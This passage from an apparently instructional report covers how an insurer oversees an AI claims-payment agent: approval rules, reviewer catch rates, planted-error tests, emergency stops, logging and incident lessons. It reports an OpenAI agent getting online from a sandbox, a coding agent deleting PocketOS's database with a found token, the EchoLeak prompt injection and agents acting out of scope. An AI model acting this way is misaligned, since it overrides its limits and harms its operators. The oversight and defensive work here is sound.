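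The row for small payments requires a new charter, which should go through the stricter review. Until the claims director signs it, those payments go to a reviewer too. Even after the director signs, the payment software would release the money, not the agent. The insurer would have to tell UK customers that the decision was automated and explain how to reach a person. It could keep sending Irish claims to reviewers, since the EU's rules are stricter.

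An unanswered request must never count as approval. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. For the insurer, this must mean holding the payment without refusing the claim. Holding a payment also does harm if a family is waiting for a plumber, so each request needs a deadline and a second person to receive it. Before a delayed payment goes out, the software should repeat its checks in case the claim has changed.

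Deadlines also depend on staffing. Six hundred reviews in a 40-hour week is 15 an hour, which takes one reviewer 45 minutes. If claims triple after a storm, 45 reviews arrive each hour, and a reviewer who can manage 20 falls behind by 25. The insurer needs trained handlers ready to help, or somebody will be tempted to raise the £500 limit the same day to reduce the backlog.

| Situation | What happens | If nobody answers in time |
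|---|---|---|
| Refusal or reduction, injury claim, suspected fraud, change of bank details, or total above £5,000 | The software blocks the agent, and a handler takes over the whole case | After one working day, the case goes to the team leader, and the customer hears about the delay |
| Customer asks for a person | A handler who was not involved reviews the case and can change the result | After five working days, the claims director assigns someone, well within the legal month |
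| Agent tries to reach another claim or an unapproved system | The software pauses the agent and alerts the duty manager | The agent stays paused, and handlers assess new claims |
| Outcome check fails, current documents conflict, or a policy date is missing | The software holds the proposal, and a handler resolves the problem | After four working hours, a deputy receives it; no money goes out |
| Payment of £500 to £5,000, or a smaller one about which the agent reports doubt | A reviewer approves, edits or rejects it before payment | After four working hours, a deputy receives it; the next day, a handler assesses the claim without the agent |
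| Payment below £500 that passes every check | The payment software releases it, and a reviewer examines 20 a week afterwards | If the sample is more than a week late, all small payments need approval again |
| Reading the assigned claim file or drafting a note | The agent proceeds, and the software logs it | No answer needed |
| Anything else | The software blocks it | It stays blocked until the claims director adds a rule |

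## Keeping human reviewers effective

The insurer's decision table sends about 600 of the agent's 1,000 weekly proposals to a reviewer. This protects the insurer only if reviewers catch the bad ones. The cost rule uses an assumed catch rate of 80%, but in experiments, people who check AI output have usually caught a smaller share.

### How many errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects, or 39%.

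In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the automatic checks, but these extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

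Participants were also poor judges of their own checking. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Reviewers' assurances that they check carefully are therefore weak evidence, as are surveys that ask people how closely they supervise AI.

Citations can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a retrieval system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 when they thought at least one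 did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so harder questions may explain some of this gap. Still, the insurer's 2024 clause is this kind of citation, because it is genuine and on the right subject but supports the wrong answer.

Other medical results are worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In another experiment, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they had been without advice.

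People tend to judge AI advice better when they know and care about the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The insurer's reviewers are experienced claims handlers, so they may do better than volunteers in a laboratory. But they see about 99 sound proposals for every bad one, so they have much less reason to be suspicious than the radiologists had.

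### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that users pay less attention to an agent that is usually right because they have little reason to examine each step. They also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill needed to recognise mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries, which weakens oversight further.

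An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides some direct evidence that attention fades after success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The evidence on skill is less direct. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so a loss of skill would probably matter. It is less clear that using agents causes such a loss. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on deskilling and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither shows that reviewers catch fewer of an agent's errors after a year in the job. Programmers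 in the experiment who often used AI agents were no better or worse at fixing defects than those who rarely did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The paper predicts the training loop but gives no example of it happening. The insurer can avoid a small version of the loop by not treating a high approval rate as evidence that the agent performs well.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions, often faster than anyone can follow. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some support for the objection. Halfway through their study, they showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants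 didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Practice probably explains part of the gain. One participant also said the results had suggested that "there might be a trap". Claims reviewers seldom find out which approved payments were wrong, so the insurer can't expect them to improve in the same way unless it tells them.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for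 trouble instead.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise in interruptions could also have a simpler explanation. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people paid no more attention than before.

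Interruptions also don't show how many errors people catch. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the mistakes users let through. Programmers can undo most of what a coding agent does, but the insurer's reviewers can't stop a payment once it has reached the customer. The measurement is a reasonable argument against requiring approval for every harmless step, but it doesn't justify letting reviewers approve payments automatically.

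### What the review screen should show

On claim 7731, the reviewer saw an amount, a payee and a one-line explanation. A better screen might have looked like this:

| Part of the screen | Claim 7731 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay £4,200 to the customer's verified account |
| Effect | The money leaves at 4 pm today, and the bank may be unable to recall it tomorrow |
| Facts used | House empty for 35 days; policy renewed in March 2026 |
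| Source passage | The 60-day clause in full, labelled "2024 edition", with a link to the page |
| What is unusual | The clause comes from an older edition than the customer's policy |
| Choices | Approve, change, reject, or pass to a handler |

The outcome checks should now stop this payment before a reviewer sees it. The same layout can help reviewers catch faults that no check covers, because it puts the facts next to the rule the agent applied.

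In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several screens for checking answers from a web-browsing agent. In one study, 12 people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each screen came with different tasks.

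The researchers then built a screen showing requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence, and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Another 12 people found errors faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Their accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which could easily be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

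Green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The screen ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong. Any ticks on the insurer's screen should therefore come from software that has checked the claim and payment records, never from the agent's own record.

A well-designed screen can still improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court papers in debt cases with and without an assistant that showed citations. With the assistant, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, review time fell by more than a quarter, and errors about the balance owed fell by 62%. Checking a debtor's address or balance against a document is fairly similar to what a claims reviewer does.

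Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with six boxes, the insurer's reviewers will approve too many proposals. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. The option to pass the claim to a handler likewise gives an unsure reviewer another choice.

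### Own view first, second reviewers, rotation and workload limits

Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that its proposal doesn't shape their thinking. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this order in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who gave their own assessment first scored 82%, those who could consult the AI from the start scored 85%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be chance. The trial provides little evidence about catching bad advice, because the AI was at least as accurate as either of those groups and the researchers planted no errors.

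In the more relevant dermatology experiment, every physician answered before seeing the system's answer, yet they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. Recording reviewers' initial answers doesn't stop them from changing their minds, but it lets software detect when they disagree with the agent. For its 100 largest payments each week, the insurer could ask reviewers to decide whether the policy covers the loss before they see the agent's decision. If the two decisions differ, a second person would review the payment. At two extra minutes per payment, this would take a little over three hours a week (an illustrative figure, like the insurer's others).

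A second reviewer will catch some of what the first one misses. If each catches 65% of errors independently, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.65)^2 \approx 88\%$$

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance that a reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. One reviewer still catches 65% on average, but two catch only about 82%. The second reviewer will add even less if they can see that a colleague has approved the payment, so the screen should hide that approval. The best evidence for using a second reviewer is the food-ordering study, whose two annotators often overlooked different defects, though they were looking for faults in conversations, not approving payments. A second review of all 600 proposals would take another 30 hours a week, so the insurer should reserve it for the largest.

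The case for rotation is based more on reasoning than on trials. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose moving people between tasks, and between versions of the same task with and without AI. The insurer has another reason to rotate its handlers, who must be able to assess claims when the agent is off. A reviewer who spends one day a week assessing claims from scratch completes about 24 at 20 minutes each. The agent no longer has to process those claims, so the work isn't wasted.

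There is some indirect evidence for limiting reviewers' workload. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it took to repair the code, so this doesn't show that reviewers catch more defects when they have more time. Turan's simulation isn't a basis for a daily limit, because the rate at which reviewers tire was assumed rather than measured. The insurer could start with a cautious limit, such as two hours of reviewing before a change of task, and adjust it after measuring its own reviewers' performance.

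### Time, expertise and authority

Reviewers need enough time for difficult cases as well as average ones. At three minutes each, 600 reviews a week take 30 hours. If 60 of them need ten minutes, the total rises to 37 hours. A manager who staffs the team for only 30 hours is in effect asking reviewers to rush the 60 cases most likely to contain a problem.

Reviewers need expertise in insurance claims rather than in using AI agents, since frequent use of agents didn't help the programmers. They must know that policy editions differ and that an invoice for repairing a leak shouldn't include a new kitchen. An office assistant with a checklist can compare two numbers, but software can do that more cheaply.

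Authority means that a reviewer can reject a payment without asking anyone or suffering for it. The experiments here didn't test this, but if the insurer pays a bonus for claims settled per hour, a reviewer who holds up a doubtful payment loses money. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend removing such targets and not giving the job to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. For example, a handler who has promised a customer payment by Friday shouldn't review that customer's claim.

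### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure what share of bad payments its reviewers catch, the insurer can plant wrong proposals among the real ones, a method that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call "canaries". It can't calculate this share from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many bad payments the reviewers missed.

A claims expert from outside the review team bases the planted proposals on mistakes the agent has made, such as an outdated clause or a second payment for the same invoice. Each concerns an invented customer, so no real claim has to wait. The payment software detects a hidden identifier on every planted proposal and blocks the payment and any letter, whatever the reviewer decides. Before the first test, someone should approve several planted proposals, change the amount on others and confirm that no payment or letter goes out.

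As soon as a reviewer decides on a planted proposal, the software reveals that it was a test and points out the fault. Reviewers who missed the fault get feedback that ordinary work doesn't give them. The software also excludes planted proposals from the agent's error rate and from any record the agent can read.

Ten planted proposals a week give 40 in four weeks. If the insurer's reviewers catch 26 of the 40, their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% range of about 50% to 78%, all below the 80% assumed in the cost rule. At 65%, a review is worth its cost only for payments above about £615, up from £500.

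The insurer should look at which errors reviewers missed. Suppose they caught 24 of 30 wrong amounts and duplicate payments, but only 2 of 10 outdated clauses. The screen probably shows the edition in small print, or not at all. Changing the screen would help every reviewer and would be a better response than telling them to concentrate harder.

The test should also count how often reviewers reject sound proposals, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 40. Asking for a reason with each rejection is useful, since a reviewer may reject a proposal with an outdated clause only because the amount looked high.

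The real catch rate may be lower than the measured one, because ten planted errors raise the share of bad proposals from 1% to about 2.6% and reviewers who expect tests look harder. This extra attention is useful but may not last, so the insurer should spread the tests unpredictably through the week instead of running them all on Monday.

Planted errors can also help to set the workload limit. If reviewers catch 75% of them in the first half of a shift and 55% in the second, the insurer would need about 90 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of detecting the drop. At ten a week across both halves, that takes 18 weeks.

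### Fairness to the reviewers

The insurer should tell staff that the tests exist, roughly how often they happen and who sees the results. Secret tests might give a slightly more accurate rate, but staff would find out within weeks and have good reason to distrust whatever the insurer introduced next. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance.

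The numbers are also too small to compare individual reviewers. If five reviewers share 40 planted errors, each gets eight. Someone who catches four has a rate of 50%, but the uncertainty range of about 22% to 78% is too wide to reliably distinguish them from a colleague who catches six. The insurer should report results for the team, show individual results only to the person concerned, and use neither in pay or disciplinary decisions. A reviewer who misses several errors in a row may need a break, some training or a better screen.

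Every planted error must also be one that a reviewer could find. Before using a proposal in the test, the insurer can give it to two experienced handlers, with the same screen reviewers use and unlimited time. If neither finds the error, it doesn't belong in the test, though it may still reveal a weakness that software or a better source document should fix.

The insurer should judge real failures by the same standard. When a bad payment gets through, the insurer should ask whether the fault was visible on the screen, whether the reviewer had time to open the sources, and whether rejecting the payment would have counted against them. On claim 7731, the reviewer could have opened the clause, but the insurer had designed a screen that left out the edition and set a workload that encouraged quick approvals. The claims director, who owns the system, should answer for the screen and the workload.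 If a reviewer opens every source and approves a payment on a forged invoice that nobody could have recognised, the insurer should record that the reviewer did the job properly.

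## Stopping the system and learning from incidents

Even attentive reviewers miss faults that their screen doesn't reveal. Suppose a large repair firm changes the layout of its invoices at nine on a Monday morning. The payment agent starts reading an optional quote for extra work as part of the bill, and proposes £800 too much. Reviewers approve the payments because the figure is printed on the invoice. At three in the afternoon, a handler notices that a customer has received money for a kitchen worktop that nobody fitted, and rings the claims director. (This case and its figures are illustrative, like the insurer's others.)

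### The order of a stop

Stopping the agent should begin with revoking the credentials that let it act. Closing the clerks' chat window would stop little beyond their new requests, because the agent runs on a server. Claims that arrive overnight start runs without a clerk, some runs are waiting for a tool to respond, and server software often restarts a program that has stopped.

1. **Withdraw the credentials.** The duty manager disables the agent's account at the sign-in service, so that it can't get new tokens. Tokens it already holds last up to ten minutes, long enough for about four more proposals, unless the business systems also check a list of cancelled tokens. The manager should disable the account rather than delete it, because deletion may remove its records too.
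2. **Halt queued actions.** A payment that a reviewer has approved is already in the payment system and no longer depends on the agent's credentials. Somebody has to freeze it there.
3. **Switch to read-only or manual work.** The agent could keep drafting proposals as text if only the amounts are in doubt, but not if it may have leaked data. If handlers take over completely, 200 claims a day at 20 minutes each need about 67 hours of work, or more than eight people.
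4. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone repairs anything, IT copies the logs, the standing instructions and the invoices, notes the model version, and suspends automatic deletion.
5. **Reverse what can be reversed.** Staff cancel payments that haven't left, ask the bank to recall recent ones, and write to customers about the rest.
6. **Tell those affected.** Customers need to know what went wrong and what happens next. If personal data reached the wrong person, the GDPR usually gives the insurer 72 hours to notify the regulator.

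The first two steps should take minutes, while the last two may take weeks. After a data leak, telling people can't wait until staff have reversed everything else.

People should reverse an agent's mistakes, although the agent would be faster. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then compound it with further actions. For example, an agent that misreads invoices would probably misread them again while calculating refunds.

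### What seven hours cost

The agent makes 25 payments an hour, and the fault makes 10% of them wrong by £800 each. Noticing takes six hours and stopping takes one:

$$25 \times 0.10 \times (6 + 1) = 17.5 \qquad 17.5 \times £800 = £14{,}000$$

About 17 wrong payments therefore go out. If reviewers had caught 65% of them, about six would have gone out, costing £4,900, and the rejections might have revealed the problem sooner.

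Each hour that the error continues costs £2,000. Cutting the time it takes to stop the system from an hour to a minute would save just under £2,000, but noticing the error after one hour instead of six would save £10,000. The insurer should therefore work on detection first. An hourly comparison of each repair firm's average bill with last month's might help, but the alert based on a weekly sample of the assistant's answers wouldn't.

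A 24-hour hold before release would prevent the whole loss. The first wrong payment couldn't leave until nine on Tuesday, 17 hours after the stop, so staff could cancel every wrong payment. A hold is a simple way to make payments reversible, as the six cyber agencies recommend. But it makes every customer wait another day, so a second person should be able to release an urgent payment early.

The hold only works if somebody notices the fault in time. If the insurer didn't stop the agent until 4 pm on Wednesday, payments approved before 4 pm on Tuesday would already have left. That is 15 working hours of faulty payments, or £30,000, compared with £46,000 without a hold.

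### Rehearsing the stop

A stopping procedure can fail even at a company that builds AI models. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

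OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, in place by November, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software checks whether a job may still run each time it requests more model output, and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers.

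This is a laboratory's system for its own research, but the insurer can copy the design by checking a stop list before every model call and tool call. The agent would also stop whenever the list was unavailable, which would sometimes halt an agent that was working properly. The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring software decides to stop the job, and in September most of the delay came after the alert.

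eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also limits how long staff may deliberate, halting a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer can work out its own rule by comparing costs. Stopping the agent for an hour passes 25 claims to handlers, who need a little over eight hours to process them. This costs about £670 at the £80 an hour implied by the earlier review costs. Letting a real fault run for an hour costs £2,000, so stopping is cheaper if the chance that the fault is real is above one in three. Stopping costs even less if the claims can wait.

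The insurer can rehearse stopping the agent on a copy of its systems, with one run in progress, one scheduled for later and one approved payment waiting to leave. Somebody on the weekend rota follows the written procedure without help from the developers, while a colleague records the time of the last action by any part of the system. The first rehearsal may well show that the deputy lacks the right to disable the account, or that the scheduled run starts anyway. The insurer should repeat the rehearsal every quarter and after any change to the agent's credentials or tools.

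### The action log

To find out what happened on Monday, an investigator needs one entry for every tool call:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Clerk 1140, Monday, 09:14 | Whether a person started the run |
| Under which authority | Token for claim 9056 only, proposals up to £5,000 | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| Which tool | Payment tool, with its version | Whether a software change caused the fault |
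| Which inputs | £2,650 to the customer's verified account; the invoice | What the agent tried to do |
| Which result | Proposal accepted; total on the claim rises from £0 to £2,650 | What changed, and what staff have to reverse |
| Who approved | Reviewer 6, 09:31, who had opened the invoice | Whether the reviewer could have seen the fault |

These entries would show that the agent proposed £2,650, but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. With those, the investigator would see that the invoice contained a bill of £1,850 and a quote of £800, and that the model that fills in the form had added them together. The agent with the payment tool had only passed on the total, so changing its instructions wouldn't help.

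The two models may have separate logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper arguing for activity logs, notes that investigators may have to combine several logs. Putting the same run number on every entry from a run makes this much easier. The agent must not be able to edit any of the logs.

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a model's written reasoning, which may include a false assumption. They warn that the reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its result. The investigator should treat the reasoning as a lead and check it by rerunning the case.

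Without detailed logs, even a well-known failure can remain unexplained. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults might need different repairs.

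Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period, with longer storage after an incident or where agents help with financial decisions. The insurer shouldn't rely on its model supplier's copy. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements that suppliers would store nothing. An overpayment may not be found until an annual audit, so the insurer should keep the payment agent's log for as long as the claim file. This means storing more personal data for longer, so the log needs the same access limits as the file.

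A simple test of the log is to give an internal auditor the number of one random payment and an hour to reconstruct what happened. If the auditor has to ask a developer, the log is incomplete.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the database and the backups stored with it through a single API call to the hosting company, Railway. A 30-hour outage followed.

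In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a customer's database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found a long-lived token on the user's computer and used it. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a route that deleted it immediately.

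A narrower token or an undo period on every route would probably have prevented the outage. A fast stop would not have, because nobody could notice the problem within nine seconds, and even a 35-second halt would have come too late.

PocketOS first heard that its data could not be recovered. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Railway has an interest in presenting its response well, but PocketOS's founder also confirmed the recovery.

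### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

An assistant can also do harm without any tools, by telling a customer something false. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, although the airline's policy required passengers to apply beforehand. GZERO Media quotes the tribunal's finding that the airline "is responsible for all the information on its website", whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to honour the discount. The airline lacked a safeguard that checked the chatbot's answers against its written policy.

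DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar German ruling from 2026, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese case from January 2026 had the opposite outcome. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked an AI about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, it offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, and an AI's promise of compensation does not bind its provider. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which was describing the airline's own terms, Liang's was a general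 AI service answering a question about someone else's university.

None of these decisions binds a court in the UK or Ireland, but they suggest that the insurer shouldn't expect to escape responsibility for a wrong statement about its own policies by blaming its software. Its assistant answers only staff, but a handler who repeats an answer to a customer speaks for the insurer. Limiting the assistant to staff gives handlers a chance to catch errors, but probably does little to reduce the insurer's liability for any they miss.

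### What incident surveys measure

Neither cases like these nor the available surveys show how often agents fail. In September 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the sample covered organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the report for Cequence, which sells security for agents and so benefits from alarming results.

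The 65% are respondents whose agents acted outside their intended scope or authorised access. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact and 36% reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* presents the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would mean that only 19% of all respondents had suffered an impact.

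The survey counts companies, not actions, so it can't show how often agents fail. The insurer's agent makes about 52,000 proposals a year. If one of them went out of scope, the insurer would be among the 65%, as would a company whose agent went out of scope every day. A company with good monitoring is also more likely to know about its incidents. Monday's 17 overpayments might not count at all, because the agent was paying home insurance claims below £5,000, as its charter allows.

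In another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their permissions. BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations* notes that the security company Zenity commissioned the study. Saying that agents "never" do something is a stronger claim than knowing of no case, and the surveys sampled different groups, so the gap between 8% and about a third doesn't show that one group's agents behave worse.

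Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera also sells security software. The cases are evidence that such damage happens and may suggest failures to test for. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures were never made public.

Public incident databases can also go out of date. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Ezell and colleagues add that these databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include the logs needed to identify a cause.

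The EMA survey is more useful on how companies respond to failures than on how often failures occur, since managers know their own procedures but may not have seen every failure. Only 32.2% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. The insurer's seven hours would therefore not be unusual. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's previous 30 days. Respondents had also paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents kept their credentials. Retiring an agent should therefore begin with revoking its credentials, as an emergency stop does.

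### Changing the system before it restarts

Before the agent restarts, the insurer uses the log to find every claim with an invoice from the repair firm since the layout changed. The search should include claims nobody has questioned.

The tester then adds the affected invoices to the release test, along with invented invoices from other firms that also contain optional quotes. The old version of the agent should fail these cases and the repaired version should pass them. If the old version passes, the tester hasn't reproduced the fault. The tester should also rerun the ordinary test claims.

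The agent's permissions should also change. For example, when an invoice has a layout that nobody has tested, the agent could be allowed to draft a proposal as text but not file it. Railway made a similar choice when it changed what its system would delete immediately, which protects customers whichever agent they use. The insurer can also add a line about optional quotes to the instructions for the model that fills in the form, but it shouldn't rely on that line.

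As an approval point, the insurer could have software hold any proposed payment that is more than £200 above the surveyor's estimate until a handler has reviewed it. If this holds 30 claims a week and each takes ten minutes to review, handlers spend five hours a week on them. If ten incidents each led to a similar rule, handlers would spend 50 hours a week, as much as if they reviewed every payment the agent proposes. Each new approval point therefore needs an end date. The insurer can remove it earlier if an automatic check catches every case of the same fault planted to test it.

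The claims director decides when to restart, and not the team that wrote the repair. The agent returns to its first stage of 50 claims a week, which handlers also assess separately. If the fault still affected 10% of claims, the chance of seeing no error in 50 would be

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

One clean week is therefore good evidence that this fault is gone, provided the 50 claims include the usual share from the repair firm. It is only weak evidence that the agent has no rarer faults, as was also the case when the agent first launched.

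Near misses should be handled the same way. If a reviewer had rejected the first overpayment at 9.20 on Monday and only corrected the amount, the insurer would have lost nothing on that claim, but the agent would have kept misreading the firm's other invoices. Each rejection and the reviewer's reason for it should therefore reach the people who maintain the agent within the hour.
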